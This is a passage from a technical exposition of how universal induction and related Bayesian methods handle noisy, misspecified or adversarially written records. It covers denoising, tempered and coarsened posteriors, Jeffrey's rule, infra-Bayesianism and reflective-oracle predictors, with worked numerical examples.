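Allowing any set as a model is also too permissive. *Orbits as Strong Models* notes that some sufficient statistics encode the number of strings of bounded complexity, which nobody can find from the data. Nikolai Vereshchagin therefore singled out *strong* models, which can be computed from the data by an algorithm that halts on every input.

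### Cleaning a noisy record

If the aim is to recover a clean record, the model can be a candidate for that record together with everything close to it. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*, define the *rate-distortion function* of x as

r_x(δ) = min K(y), over strings y that differ from x in at most a share δ of their bits.

For each tolerance δ, the function gives the description length of the simplest approximation within δ. Its definition uses a slightly different version of description length, which changes the values only by small terms.

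Suppose x is picked at random from the strings that differ from a clean string y in at most a share δ of the bits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi look for the simplest string within the same distance of x. They show that, with high probability, the differences between this string and x look like a random choice among all error patterns of the permitted size. The differences then contain no simple regularity, so the string is a good candidate for y. Vereshchagin and Vitányi also prove that among approximations of a given complexity, the one closest to x captures the most of x's simple properties.

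The argument holds only if the errors are random and δ is known. If an adversary flips every hundredth bit, the errors follow a short rule, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the search will separate them from the original. No single tolerance suits every record, either. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the rate-distortion function can have almost any shape. For one of their strings, raising the tolerance from a sixth of the bits to a third barely shortens the description.

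The best approximation is also uncomputable, so in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi replaced description length with the output size of a compression program. They searched for good approximations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines its best candidates.

One experiment started with a black-and-white picture of a cross, 64 pixels by 64, with 377 of its 4,096 pixels inverted. The noisy picture compressed to 3,179 bits. Without access to the original, the search found the candidate with the shortest total description, counting both picture and noise. That candidate took 260 bits and had only three wrong pixels. A simple filter that inverted any pixel that differed from at least five of its eight neighbours left 40 errors, nearly all along the edges of the cross.

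A grey picture of a mouse, with noise in every pixel, was harder. The candidate with the shortest total description was simpler than the best one available and had lost some faint structure. De Rooij and Vitányi suspect that the compressor caused this, because it handles noise badly. It used 2,736 bits to encode the noise in the cross, although a list of the inverted pixels takes only about 1,810 bits.

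Their last test used a passage from *The Picture of Dorian Gray* with 68 random typing errors. To help the compressor recognise English, they gave it the rest of the novel's first two chapters. The search corrected 26 errors, left 20 alone, changed 22 into different errors and added four new ones, leaving 46. For example, it changed "JeaFned", a corruption of "learned", to "yearned".

The search picks the simplest text near the corrupted one, and "yearned" is plausible English. A sensor's record can go wrong in the same way. If the orbits took 100 bits to describe, a search that cleaned the 1,000 light readings would delete all ten eclipses, and the result would look like the record of a perfect sensor.

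### A lower price for mismatches

Solomonoff induction gives each bit of program length the same weight as each bit of log loss. *Loss-Complexity Landscape and Model Structure Functions* (2025) replaces description length with a computable measure of complexity and shows how a fixed limit on complexity corresponds to a fixed penalty per unit of complexity. That suggests changing the weight of program length relative to log loss.

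A *tempered posterior* does this by raising each hypothesis's probability for the data to a power w, usually below one:

weight of ν after x ∝ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)^w.

The penalty on a hypothesis ν, in bits, is now K(ν) plus w times its log loss. Setting w = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and with w = 0 the data have no effect. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that statisticians mostly use values of w below one to guard against overconfidence when their model of the data is wrong.

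For the eclipse theory, a power below one is a delay. The sunshine theory now loses only w·h(e) bits per reading, so the two theories draw level at

n = D / (w · h(e)).

A power of 0.1 makes the correction take ten times as much data. With a 20-bit handicap, it takes about 30 eclipses instead of three. With a million-bit handicap, one reading per second and eclipses in 1% of readings, it takes nearly four years instead of about five months.

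The loss bound weakens by the same factor. Let p be the probability that the tempered mixture gives to the observed bit at some step. By Jensen's inequality, p^w is at least the weighted average of the hypotheses' own probabilities raised to the power w. Multiplying these averages over all steps gives at least 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x)^w, and therefore

total loss ≤ ν's loss + K(ν)/w.

For a 1,000-bit hypothesis and w = 0.1, the predictor may lose 10,000 bits more than the hypothesis does, compared with 1,000 bits more for ordinary universal induction.

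Tempering also breaks the agreement between the two ways of writing M. In the program sum, each program gives the record a probability of 1 or 0, and raising 1 or 0 to a power changes nothing. In the mixture, tempering reduces the penalty on hypotheses that involve chance but leaves deterministic ones unchanged. Suppose a 600-bit program exactly prints a record of 1,000 apparently patternless bits. Without tempering, it beats the fair-coin hypothesis, which loses 1,000 bits. With w = 0.1, the fair coin loses only 100 bits, plus a few for its own description, and the exact program needs about 6,000 readings to catch up. Tempering therefore favours theories that attribute a pattern to random faults.

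Choosing the power is difficult too. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a result that, for powers within a bounded range, the forecasts approach those of the best-fitting parameter values as data accumulate, so in large samples the power hardly affects the forecasts. A common way to test a model is to compare the real data with data simulated from it. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that in the standard linear model with bell-curve errors, one such test can't distinguish one power from another.

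### Conditioning on being close to the truth

Miller and Dunson offer a justification for tempering. They suppose that some ideal data follow the model exactly and that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of them. It would then be a mistake to condition on the ideal data being equal to the observed data. Their *coarsened posterior* conditions only on the two being close:

P(hypothesis | distance between ideal and observed data < R).

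Since nobody knows the right tolerance R, they give it a probability distribution with an average of 1/α. They measure distance by relative entropy, the average extra log loss from using one set of frequencies to predict the other. The coarsened posterior is then approximately a tempered posterior with power

1 / (1 + n/α).

This power shrinks as the record grows, so n readings count as n/(1 + n/α), which never exceeds α. If α is 1,250, a million readings count as about 1,248.

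Miller and Dunson illustrate this with a test of whether a coin is fair. To allow for corruption that might shift the frequency of heads by about 0.02, they set α to 1/(2 × 0.02²), or 1,250. When they simulated data with 51% heads, the ordinary posterior eventually rejected the fair coin, while the coarsened posterior still gave it a high probability. With 56% heads, well beyond the tolerance, the coarsened posterior rejected the fair coin too.

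When eclipses occur in 1% of readings, the sunshine theory loses 0.081 bits per reading to the eclipse theory. With the same setting, at most 1,250 readings count, so the total loss can never exceed about 101 bits. If the eclipse theory is 150 bits longer, it will never catch up, even though it is true. The table compares the methods at this eclipse rate.

| Method | Readings until level, D = 100 | Readings until level, D = 1,000,000 |
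|---|---|---|
| Ordinary universal induction | 1,240 | 12.4 million |
| Power of 0.1 | 12,400 | 124 million |
| Coarsened, α = 1,250 | 126,000 | never |
| Free allowance of 2% | never | never |

Miller and Dunson think lasting uncertainty is appropriate, because if corruption is always possible, no amount of data can remove all doubt. They also have a different purpose in mind. In one of their examples, the data fall into two lopsided groups, but the model uses symmetrical bell curves to describe groups. The ordinary posterior adds more and more bell curves as the data grow, while the coarsened one settles on two. This helps a scientist who wants to know the main groups but not their exact shape. Someone who wants to know what the small discrepancies are, as with the eclipses, needs a method that keeps taking them into account.

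Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, found that coarsening is robust in many cases but can fail in simple ones. Coarsening has no formal guarantee of correctness, and finding a suitable tolerance may mean repeating a slow computation dozens of times.

Other methods discount some readings more than others. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) reweights the data points in the model's favour, within a tolerance. With a 1% tolerance, this method could give every eclipse a weight of zero when fitting the sunshine theory. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) estimates the share of corrupted data together with the model, so nobody has to guess it. But if the sunshine theory were the only model available, such a method would presumably estimate the share at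 about 1% and count the eclipses as corruption.

### When the reading itself is uncertain

All these methods apply one discount or tolerance to the whole record. Sometimes the doubt concerns a single reading, as when an experimenter thinks the dial showed a 0 but is only 90% sure. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). As *Paraconsistent and paracomplete probabilities* (2026) explains, it changes the probability of the uncertain observation and leaves the probabilities conditional on that observation as they were. If the experimenter's probability for a 0 is now q, then for any hypothesis H,

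new P(H) = q · P(H | 0) + (1 − q) · P(H | 1).

On the toy machine with four programs, after the record 11, program A has a normalised probability of 80% and predicts a 1, while program C has 20% and predicts a 0. A certain 0 would eliminate A, but Jeffrey's rule with q = 90% leaves A with a probability of 10% and gives C 90%. If the sixth reading is then a certain 1, it eliminates C, which predicts a 0 there, and A can recover.

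But "90% sure" is ambiguous. It might mean that the experimenter reads the dial correctly nine times out of ten, whatever it shows. The reading is then *virtual evidence*, which Judea Pearl introduced and *Patient-level Information Extraction by Consistent Integration of Textual and Tabular Evidence* (2025) applies to medical records. We treat it as an ordinary observation that is nine times as probable if the dial showed a 0 as if it showed a 1. The weights become 0.8 × 0.1 for A and 0.2 × 0.9 for C, so A has a probability of 31%. Jeffrey's rule gives only 10%, because it treats the 90% as the experimenter's final opinion, which already takes the earlier evidence for A into account.

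*Partial Markov Categories* (2025) proves that Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence agree when the observation is certain. Otherwise, the difference can matter a good deal. If one assistant sets the probability of a 0 to 90% and another then sets it to 60%, Jeffrey's rule gives a final probability of 60%, or 90% if the order is reversed. *Quantum Belief Characterization* (2026) attributes this dependence on order to the evidence having meaning only relative to what the person already believes. Virtual evidence gives the same result in either order.

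The main difficulty for universal induction is obtaining the 90% figure. The predictor receives only bits, and neither rule can derive a reading's reliability from the reading alone. *Jeffrey's update rule as a minimizer of Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2025) proves that repeated use of Jeffrey's rule never makes the predicted frequencies fit the observed ones worse, but the proof assumes a known observation channel. Suppose that 26% of a sensor's readings are 0s. If its designers say that it misreports 10% of readings in each direction, the estimated share of true 0s tends to 20%. If they say that it never errs, the estimate is 26%, which fits the readings just as perfectly.

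The experimenter could record their confidence in each reading as additional bits. Ordinary conditioning then works again, and the mixture can learn what usually follows a reading marked "90%". But it can learn how often such readings are right only if the record also includes the true values from another source. An adversary who controls the sensor can also mark every false reading "99%".

### Noise that no hypothesis describes

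Statisticians use these methods because ordinary Bayesian learning can fail badly when its hypotheses describe the noise wrongly. Grünwald and Langford prove in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that it can even stay wrong forever.

Their learner must choose a rule for sorting examples into two classes. It assumes that each rule errs at random, with the same probability on every example. In one case their theorem covers, a single good rule is wrong on about 20% of examples, and each rule in an infinite list of bad rules is wrong on about 30%. Every bad rule is right on the easy 40% of examples. On the hard 60%, each bad rule is right or wrong with equal probability, independently of the others.

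After 1,000 examples, about 600 of them hard, any particular bad rule has a chance of about 2^(−600) of having been right every time. But there are infinitely many bad rules, so one of roughly the first 2^600 has probably been right every time. Under the priors that Grünwald and Langford consider, specifying that rule takes about 600 bits. The good rule has made about 200 errors, which take 1,000 × h(0.2), or 722 bits, to encode. The bad rule therefore leads by about 122 bits, although it will be wrong on about 30% of new examples. After 2,000 examples, that rule has made errors too, but another bad rule has been right on all 1,200 hard examples and leads the good rule by about 244 bits.

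The learner never stops making more errors than the best rule, even if that rule starts with nearly all the prior weight. The result holds for a learner that keeps only the best hypothesis, for a common form of the minimum description length principle, and (with a small change to the hard examples) for the full Bayesian average. The gap can approach 16 percentage points, with the best rule wrong 20% of the time and the learner 36%.

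A learner can avoid the trap by scoring rules differently. Grünwald and Langford suggest minimising

observed error rate + √( (ln 1/P(c) + ln m) / 2m ),

where P(c) is the prior weight of rule c and m is the number of examples. After 1,000 examples, the lucky rule scores 0 + 0.46. The good rule, with a prior weight of one half, scores 0.20 + 0.06 and wins. They prove that this learner's error rate converges to that of the best rule.

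Universal induction avoids this failure in another way, because its mixture contains every computable pattern of noise, including the one that makes the learner fail. The learner fails because none of its hypotheses is true. Each combines one rule with a constant error rate, but the real chance of error depends on whether an example is easy. A short program could check whether the first 30 bad rules agree. If they do, the example is almost certainly easy and they are right. If not, the program can follow the good rule. It would be wrong about only 20% of the hard examples, or 12% of all examples, which is a lower error rate than that of any rule on the learner's list. By the convergence theorem, universal induction would approach the same error rate if each example in its record included those rules' answers.

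If the noise isn't computable, only the loss bound applies, and it only weakly limits how often the likelier answer is wrong. Grünwald and Langford use the same kind of argument to put an upper limit on their Bayesian learner's average error rate. If the best rule is wrong 20% of the time, that limit is 72%, which is higher than the 50% error rate expected from tossing a coin.

Practical approximations to universal induction limit program length or running time, which may exclude the true pattern of noise even when it is computable. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that this kind of exclusion can cause errors even in a simple problem. They fitted polynomial curves to points whose true trend was a flat line. Half the points were scattered around the line, and the other half lay exactly on it, all at the same spot. The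 model assumed equal scatter everywhere. After 100 points, ordinary Bayesian averaging produced a curve with spurious bends. The points exactly on the line caused this failure, since the same method did well without them.

Tempering helps here. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, chooses the power from the data. The chosen power was about 0.4, and the method predicted well. In their experiments, it did hardly any worse than ordinary Bayes when the noise model was right. They add that ordinary Bayes is still fine for anyone who cares only about log loss. It has trouble on other measures, such as the distance between the curve and the truth.

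A physical predictor considers only finitely many programs, so it can't have an endless supply of rules that fit the data by luck. However, when Grünwald and van Ommen used a large but finite model, ordinary Bayes recovered only after far more data than it would have needed with the right noise model.

Robust methods lose some accuracy when the data are clean. In one experiment in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (2026), a measure of error on clean data was near zero for ordinary Bayes and 0.07 for a robust alternative. Corrupting 10% of the data raised the error to over 2 for ordinary Bayes, but only to 0.14 for the robust method.

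Describing the noise more accurately avoids that drawback. Grünwald and Langford mention decision trees, which sort examples by a series of questions, with a separate error rate for each final branch. Such trees can represent any way the errors depend on the input, but they give the learner many more hypotheses to consider. A predictor with limited computing power may be unable to describe every source of noise this way, and might do better with hypotheses that leave some of it out.

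## Can it learn the reliable part and leave the rest open?

Every hypothesis in the universal mixture assigns a probability to every bit of the record, including the bits an adversary writes. A hypothesis that uses the rule "each even bit copies the bit before it" must therefore also assign probabilities to the odd bits, for instance by assuming they are coin tosses. If an adversary writes the odd bits, that assumption is false, and it can make the copying rule harder to learn.

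An *incomplete model* constrains some features of the observations and leaves the rest open. Formally, it is the set of all probability distributions that satisfy the constraint. The set for the copying rule includes a distribution in which the odd bits are fair coin tosses, one in which they are all 1s, and one for each sequence an adversary might write.

The constraint can also involve chance. Suppose an almanac lists the bit a light sensor should record each hour. The sensor records the listed bit with probability at least 0.9, and an adversary controls it the rest of the time. The probability that the next bit is 1 then lies in [0.9, 1] if the almanac lists a 1, and in [0, 0.1] if it lists a 0. A hypothesis with random faults in 10% of readings assigns one fixed probability from each interval. The incomplete model contains that hypothesis, and also those in which the adversary does nothing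 for a year and then spoils every reading they can.

The limit of 0.9 applies to each reading separately, whatever has been recorded so far. It is as if someone rolled a ten-sided die before each reading and gave the adversary control of the sensor only on a ten. The adversary can plan ahead and read the forecasts, but can't choose when to interfere.

Without the almanac, the claim "the sensor is right at least 90% of the time" would fit every possible record, because the world might have been in whatever state made the record right.

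### Forecasts as prices

In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, Kosoy (2017) proves that a predictor can learn from such sets directly. For any countable list of incomplete models that meet some technical conditions, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts approach, with probability one, every model on the list that the true source satisfies. The source can otherwise be arbitrarily complicated, and an adversary may even choose it in response to the forecasts.

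The forecasts approach the set but need not approach the source. With the light sensor, the probability of the listed bit eventually gets close to 0.9 or rises above it, but the theorem doesn't determine how far above. If the source satisfies several models, the forecasts approach all of them.

Kosoy's construction treats forecasts as prices in a betting market. If the forecaster gives the listed bit a probability of 0.7, a ticket that pays 1 if that bit arrives costs 0.70. A gambler who trusts the almanac buys one and expects to gain at least 0.20, whatever the adversary does. If the price stayed at 0.70 forever, the gambler's winnings would grow without limit.

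Kosoy uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some set of prices always prevents the gamblers, taken together, from making a net profit. Each gambler has a finite budget, so the others can lose only a limited amount, and no single gambler can win more than that. The price therefore can't stay well outside the interval.

This argument only works if the sets are *convex*, meaning that any weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. If a forecast lies outside a closed convex set, some single bet is favourable under every distribution in the set. The sensor's set is convex because an adversary can also toss a coin to choose between two strategies.

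Observations can take more than two values. If each one is a number from 0 to 3, a model might require only that the next one be odd. In another of Kosoy's examples, a sensor reports one of three symbols, and the model requires each symbol to have a probability of at least 0.1. This model fits any process observed through a sensor that replaces 30% of its reports with a random symbol.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't limit how many bad forecasts come first. It also uses a weaker measure of distance than the usual Bayesian results. Roughly speaking, someone has to choose in advance how far ahead the forecasts need to be reliable, and the forecaster depends on that choice. For the copying rule, the forecaster becomes almost certain that the pair 50 places ahead will match, but the theorem doesn't cover the claim that every future pair will.

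### Planning for the worst case

A range of probabilities is awkward to act on. Suppose a ticket costs 0.95 and pays 1 if the listed bit arrives. It is a bad purchase if the probability is 0.9 and a good one if it is 0.99, and the model's range includes both.

Kosoy and Alexander Appel turned incomplete models into a theory of action called *infra-Bayesianism*. They introduced it in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, under the names Vanessa and Diffractor. For each plan, the agent works out the lowest expected reward across the environments in the set, then chooses the plan where this figure is highest. They call whatever picks the worst environment "Murphy". In the ticket example, Murphy picks a probability of 0.9, so buying loses 0.05 on average and the agent declines.

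The agent's expected reward is guaranteed to be at least the worst-case value for its plan, whichever environment in the set is the real one. A similar guarantee holds in the long run if the agent has to learn which of several sets applies, provided that the sets are learnable.

Learning from observations turned out to be harder than choosing a plan. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, the agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". It doesn't know which of two environments it is in. The first, COPY, pays 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. The second, REVERSE HEADS, pays 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails. When it lands heads, this environment pays 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". Saying "tails" after tails is clearly right, which leaves two serious plans:

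| Plan | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Before the toss, the agent should plan to say "tails" whatever happens. If the coin lands heads, an ordinary update does not shift the agent toward either environment, because both gave heads a probability of one half. Each answer now yields 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so the agent becomes indifferent between its original plan and a worse one.

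The agent can fix this by recording, for each environment, the expected reward from the branch that didn't happen, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. It then adds the reward from the remaining branch, weighted by that branch's probability of one half. The total for "heads" is 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and the total for "tails" is 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are again 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent says "tails" as planned. A hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism is therefore a set of pairs, each made up of a weighted distribution and a number for the expected reward from branches that didn't happen.

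An agent that plans for the worst case forgoes what it could have gained in better cases. If the adversary corrupts less than it could and the sensor is right 99% of the time, the agent gives up 0.04 on every ticket it declines. It would buy if it used a narrower model in which the sensor is right at least 98% of the time. An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many such models, so it can come to rely on the narrower one if its prior includes that model and the model is true.

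One critic was suspicious of choosing plans by their worst case, because in the worst case one has a stroke in the next few seconds, and nobody plans their day around that. Kosoy replied that the agent assumes the worst only about things that no hypothesis in its prior constrains, and a hypothesis can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke. A commenter raised the harder case of an unconstrained meteor that might destroy everything tomorrow. Most plans are then equally worthless in the worst case, but saying goodbye keeps some of its value, so the agent might spend a lot of time on goodbyes. How serious this problem is depends on how much weight the agent gives to hypotheses that leave the meteor unconstrained.

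In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel apply the same tools to an observer who is part of the world. They object that writing hypotheses from the observer's point of view makes some strange events too easy to describe. "All the pixels go black" takes few bits to specify, so "when all the pixels go black, the laws of physics change" is only slightly longer than ordinary physics. But throwing a towel over a camera also turns the pixels black, and that shouldn't cast doubt on physics. Their hypotheses instead describe physical states together with the outputs of programs, with no separate rule connecting the world to a camera. They then use a calculation called the *bridge transform* to work out which programs the physical world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if its physical state would be different if the program's output were different. The agent finds itself wherever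 the world runs the agent's source code. This approach needs sets of distributions, because an agent that is already certain of a program's output can't consider what would change if the output were different. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge the odd consequence that the agent can learn that the world is running a program but can never rule it out, which forces it to regard extra running programs as harmless or better. An agent that cares only about its own experiences must then treat death as the worst possible outcome and additional copies of itself as a benefit. Kosoy and Appel had not yet proved that their agents learn faster than ordinary ones.

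### An oracle that may answer at random

Kosoy's forecaster is a new predictor built from a list of incomplete models. Another question is whether a version of Solomonoff's mixture already learns these models without being given a list.

The obstacle is that no program can compute M's forecasts, so M's mixture excludes predictors that rely on them. One such predictor follows M on the odd bits and copies on the even ones. It has a short description and would do at least as well as M on any record that obeys the copying rule. If it were in the mixture, dominance would guarantee that M did nearly as well, but dominance only applies to predictors in the mixture.

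Giving the programs an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about M, does not solve the problem. The mixture over these stronger programs is harder to compute than M, and the programs still cannot compute its forecasts. Kusum (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the same gap reappears with every oracle whose answers are fixed.

A *reflective oracle*, a relative of the device that Meulemans and colleagues use, avoids contradiction by answering some questions at random. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) allows programs to toss coins and to ask the oracle only whether the probability that a given program prints a 1 is greater than p. That program may consult the same oracle, and may even be the one asking the question. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability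 is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, with any odds.

The last clause covers a program that queries the oracle for a forecast of its own output and does the opposite. Suppose the query is whether the program is more than 50% likely to print a 1. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always print 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always print 1, so either answer would be false. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints a 1 exactly half the time, and the rules then allow a random answer. No other odds work. If the oracle answered yes 30% of the time, for example, the program would print a 1 with probability 70%, so the oracle should always answer yes.

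The oracle's chance of answering yes depends on the question. If the same kind of program asks about 60% instead of 50%, the oracle must answer yes 40% of the time, so that the program prints a 1 exactly 60% of the time.

Programs can also ask about one another in circles, so the odds for one question may depend on the odds for many others. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some assignment of odds satisfies all the conditions at once. They were interested in games such as matching pennies, where one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they don't. If each player could foresee the other's choice for certain, no prediction would be consistent. With a reflective oracle, both players choose at random, as game theory recommends.

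The definition for sequence prediction also covers programs that sometimes fall silent. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) requires the oracle to behave as if the missing probability belonged to one symbol or another. On the toy machine with four programs, the surviving weight after the record 11 put about 67% on a 1, 17% on a 0 and 17% on silence. An oracle could therefore treat the probability of a 1 as any single figure between 67% and 83%. This turns every program into a proper probability distribution, with no probability lost to silence.

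Any program can now find out any other program's forecast to whatever accuracy it needs. It asks whether the probability of a 1 is above one half, then whether it is above one quarter or three quarters, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten questions narrow it to about a thousandth. (If the threshold happens to equal the probability, the answer is random, but both halves then contain the right value at their edge.)

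It follows that the predictor belongs to its own class. Take the list of all programs that may consult the oracle. The oracle fills in any missing probability, and each resulting distribution ν gets weight 2^(−K(ν)), as before. A program with the oracle can look up the forecasts of everything on the list, so it can approximate the weighted sum from below. It can then print bits with at least the probabilities that the sum gives them, and the oracle fills in whatever is still missing. Because this program consults the oracle, it is already on the list. This *reflective predictor* dominates every hypothesis in its class and is itself one of them.

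### Correcting the forecast with a partial rule

Kusum shows that this predictor learns incomplete models without being given them. Each model must be a computable rule that gives, for each possible record so far, an interval with lower limit l and upper limit u for the probability that the next bit is 1. Where the rule doesn't constrain that probability, the interval is [0, 1].

The corrected predictor takes the reflective predictor's forecast and moves it to the nearest point in the interval. In the light sensor example, when the almanac lists a 1, a forecast of 0.7 becomes 0.9, while a forecast of 0.95 stays the same. Where the interval is [0, 1], no forecast changes.

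The corrected predictor is a hypothesis in the reflective class, because a program can query the oracle for the original forecast, calculate l and u, and adjust the forecast. The program's description needs only the rule for the limits plus a fixed number of bits. It doesn't need to describe the adversary, because the program uses the original forecast for anything the rule leaves open.

Dominance then implies that the reflective predictor's total log loss on any record exceeds the corrected predictor's by at most K(l,u) + C bits, where K(l,u) is the length of the rule and C is a constant.

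It remains to show that each correction is worth something. Suppose the forecast was 0.7, the interval is [0.9, 1], and the true probability of a 1 is 0.9, the least favourable case. The correction saves 0.36 bits if a 1 arrives and costs 1.58 bits if a 0 does. On average it saves

0.9 × 0.363 − 0.1 × 1.585 = 0.168 bits.

If the true probability is higher, the rule saves more. A 100-bit rule can save only about 100 bits in total, ignoring C, so the expected number of forecasts of 0.7 or lower in these positions is at most about 600 over the whole infinite record.

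In general, a forecast at distance d from the interval gives an expected saving of at least 2d², measured in natural units. If d_t is the distance at step t, then

expected sum of d_t² ≤ (K(l,u) + C) · ln 2 / 2.

For a 100-bit rule, again ignoring C, the right side is about 34.7. Each forecast that misses its interval by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such misses is at most about 3,500. The bound holds for every source that stays within the limits, however complicated, even if it reacts to the forecasts. It has the same form as Solomonoff's convergence bound, but uses the length of the rule instead of the length of the entire source.

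#### What it adds for selected bits

The earlier theorems on selected bits covered rules that always hold. They left open whether universal induction learns a probabilistic rule, such as that an even bit copies its predecessor with probability 0.9, when an adversary writes the odd bits. This is a special case of Kusum's theorem in which both limits equal the stated probability. The theorem shows that, with probability one, the reflective predictor's forecast that an even bit will copy its predecessor converges to 0.9. The result covers only the reflective predictor, and the question remains open for normalised M.

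When a rule is always right, the dominance step alone gives a stronger result. The corrected predictor has zero log loss on the selected bits and matches the reflective predictor on all the others. The reflective predictor's total log loss on the selected bits is therefore at most K(l,u) + C on every sequence that obeys the rule. For a 100-bit rule, the probabilities it assigns to the wrong bit add up to at most about 69, whereas with normalised M they could add up to infinity. The reflective predictor therefore has no fearful sequences.

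The interval [0.9, 1] can be false when an adversary chooses when to interfere. Suppose again that they may spoil any one even bit in each successive hundred even bits, and pick which one at the last moment. When they act, the probability of a correct copy is zero, so the interval is false for that bit. However, Kusum extends the theorem to events that concern a block of coming bits. At the start of each block of 200 bits, the event "at least 99 of the next 100 copies will be right" is certain, and the reflective predictor's probability for it converges to 1, so the predictor learns how much damage to expect but not where. The bound is looser for blocks. With a 100-bit rule, using blocks of 200 bits raises the limit on the summed squares from about 35 to about 7,500.

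The reflective predictor is also *calibrated* on every sequence, in a slightly weakened sense. When it gives a 1 a probability near 70%, the next bit is a 1 roughly 70% of the time. Forecasts near the edge of the chosen range count for less, and the guarantee holds only if the total weight of the forecasts in the range grows without limit. If the range had a sharp edge instead, an adversary who always records the less expected bit could defeat the claim. Every forecast just above 50% would precede a 0 and every forecast just below it a 1, so a range that began exactly at 50% would contain no 1s. With gradual edges, a range that includes forecasts slightly above 50% but excludes those slightly below it gives very little weight to the ones slightly above.

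Incomplete models don't bring back the free margin of error that let the sunshine theory survive for ever, because they don't compete for weight in the reflective mixture. They appear only in the proof, as a standard that the forecasts must meet if the model is true. A record with real eclipses contradicts the model "the sun always shines and each reading is right with probability at least 0.9", because a working sensor is certain to record a 0 during an eclipse. The theorem then doesn't require the forecasts to meet that model's standard, and the eclipse theory wins in the usual way.

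### Taking the untrusted stream as given

If we know in advance which parts of the record an adversary writes, there is a simpler way to avoid predicting them. *Online algorithmic probability*, which Alexey Chernov and colleagues defined in 2008, divides the record into inputs and labels and predicts only the labels. Its hypotheses are programs that read one input at a time and print a label after each. Only a wrong label eliminates a program, so a new input leaves every program's weight unchanged. AIXI treats its own actions as inputs in the same way.

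Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that if a k-bit program computes every label correctly, the probabilities assigned to wrong labels add up to at most about 0.69k, whatever inputs the adversary supplies. For a 100-bit rule, that limit is about 69. The limit is the same as when a k-bit program prints a whole sequence, because the inputs add nothing to the total log loss. It holds even without normalisation.

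The drawback is that programs gain no weight for predicting the inputs. For example, the tide readings that supported the eclipse theory would no longer support it if the predictor took them as inputs, although any program could still use them in its predictions.

The division into inputs and labels also has to stay fixed. Bauwens and Kuznetsov point out that someone might want one consistent set of probabilities for several possible catastrophes defined by overlapping parts of the record. What counts as a catastrophe might even depend on the inputs. The online version can't handle such cases, whereas the reflective predictor uses one set of forecasts for every rule.

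The table compares the limits for a 100-bit rule, with unknown constants left out.

| Predictor | What it learns | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised M | Computable rules that fix selected bits | Squared errors sum to about 10^68 |
| Online algorithmic probability | Computable rules that fix labels, with the inputs given | Errors sum to 69 |
| Kosoy's forecaster | Any suitable convex constraint on its list | Convergence, with no rate |
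| Reflective predictor | Computable intervals for the next bit | Expected squared distances sum to 35 |

### What the rule has to supply

For the reflective predictor, the limits l and u must be computable from the record so far. The light sensor meets this condition only if a program can compute the almanac. If the correct reading depends on something no program can calculate from earlier observations, such as whether a stranger opens the curtains, the interval has no computable limits and the theorem doesn't apply.

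As with M, the guarantee covers only the record. If the almanac and the sensor both count bright moonlight as sunshine, the forecasts still approach the right interval, but a 1 in the record doesn't always mean the sun is up.

These predictors are also all uncomputable. The reflective predictor is the closest to usable, because Wyeth and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is *limit-computable*. This means a program can produce a series of guesses at the oracle's answers that eventually settle on the right values, although nobody can tell from the series how close the current guess is. Wyeth and Hutter consider a version of AIXI built on such an oracle an excellent approach to embedded agents, since one can run the approximation for as long as time allows and use its latest answer. Their main reservation is that this version still describes a reasoner with unlimited computing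 power. The bound of 3,500 misses applies to that ideal reasoner, and an approximation that stops early may exceed it.
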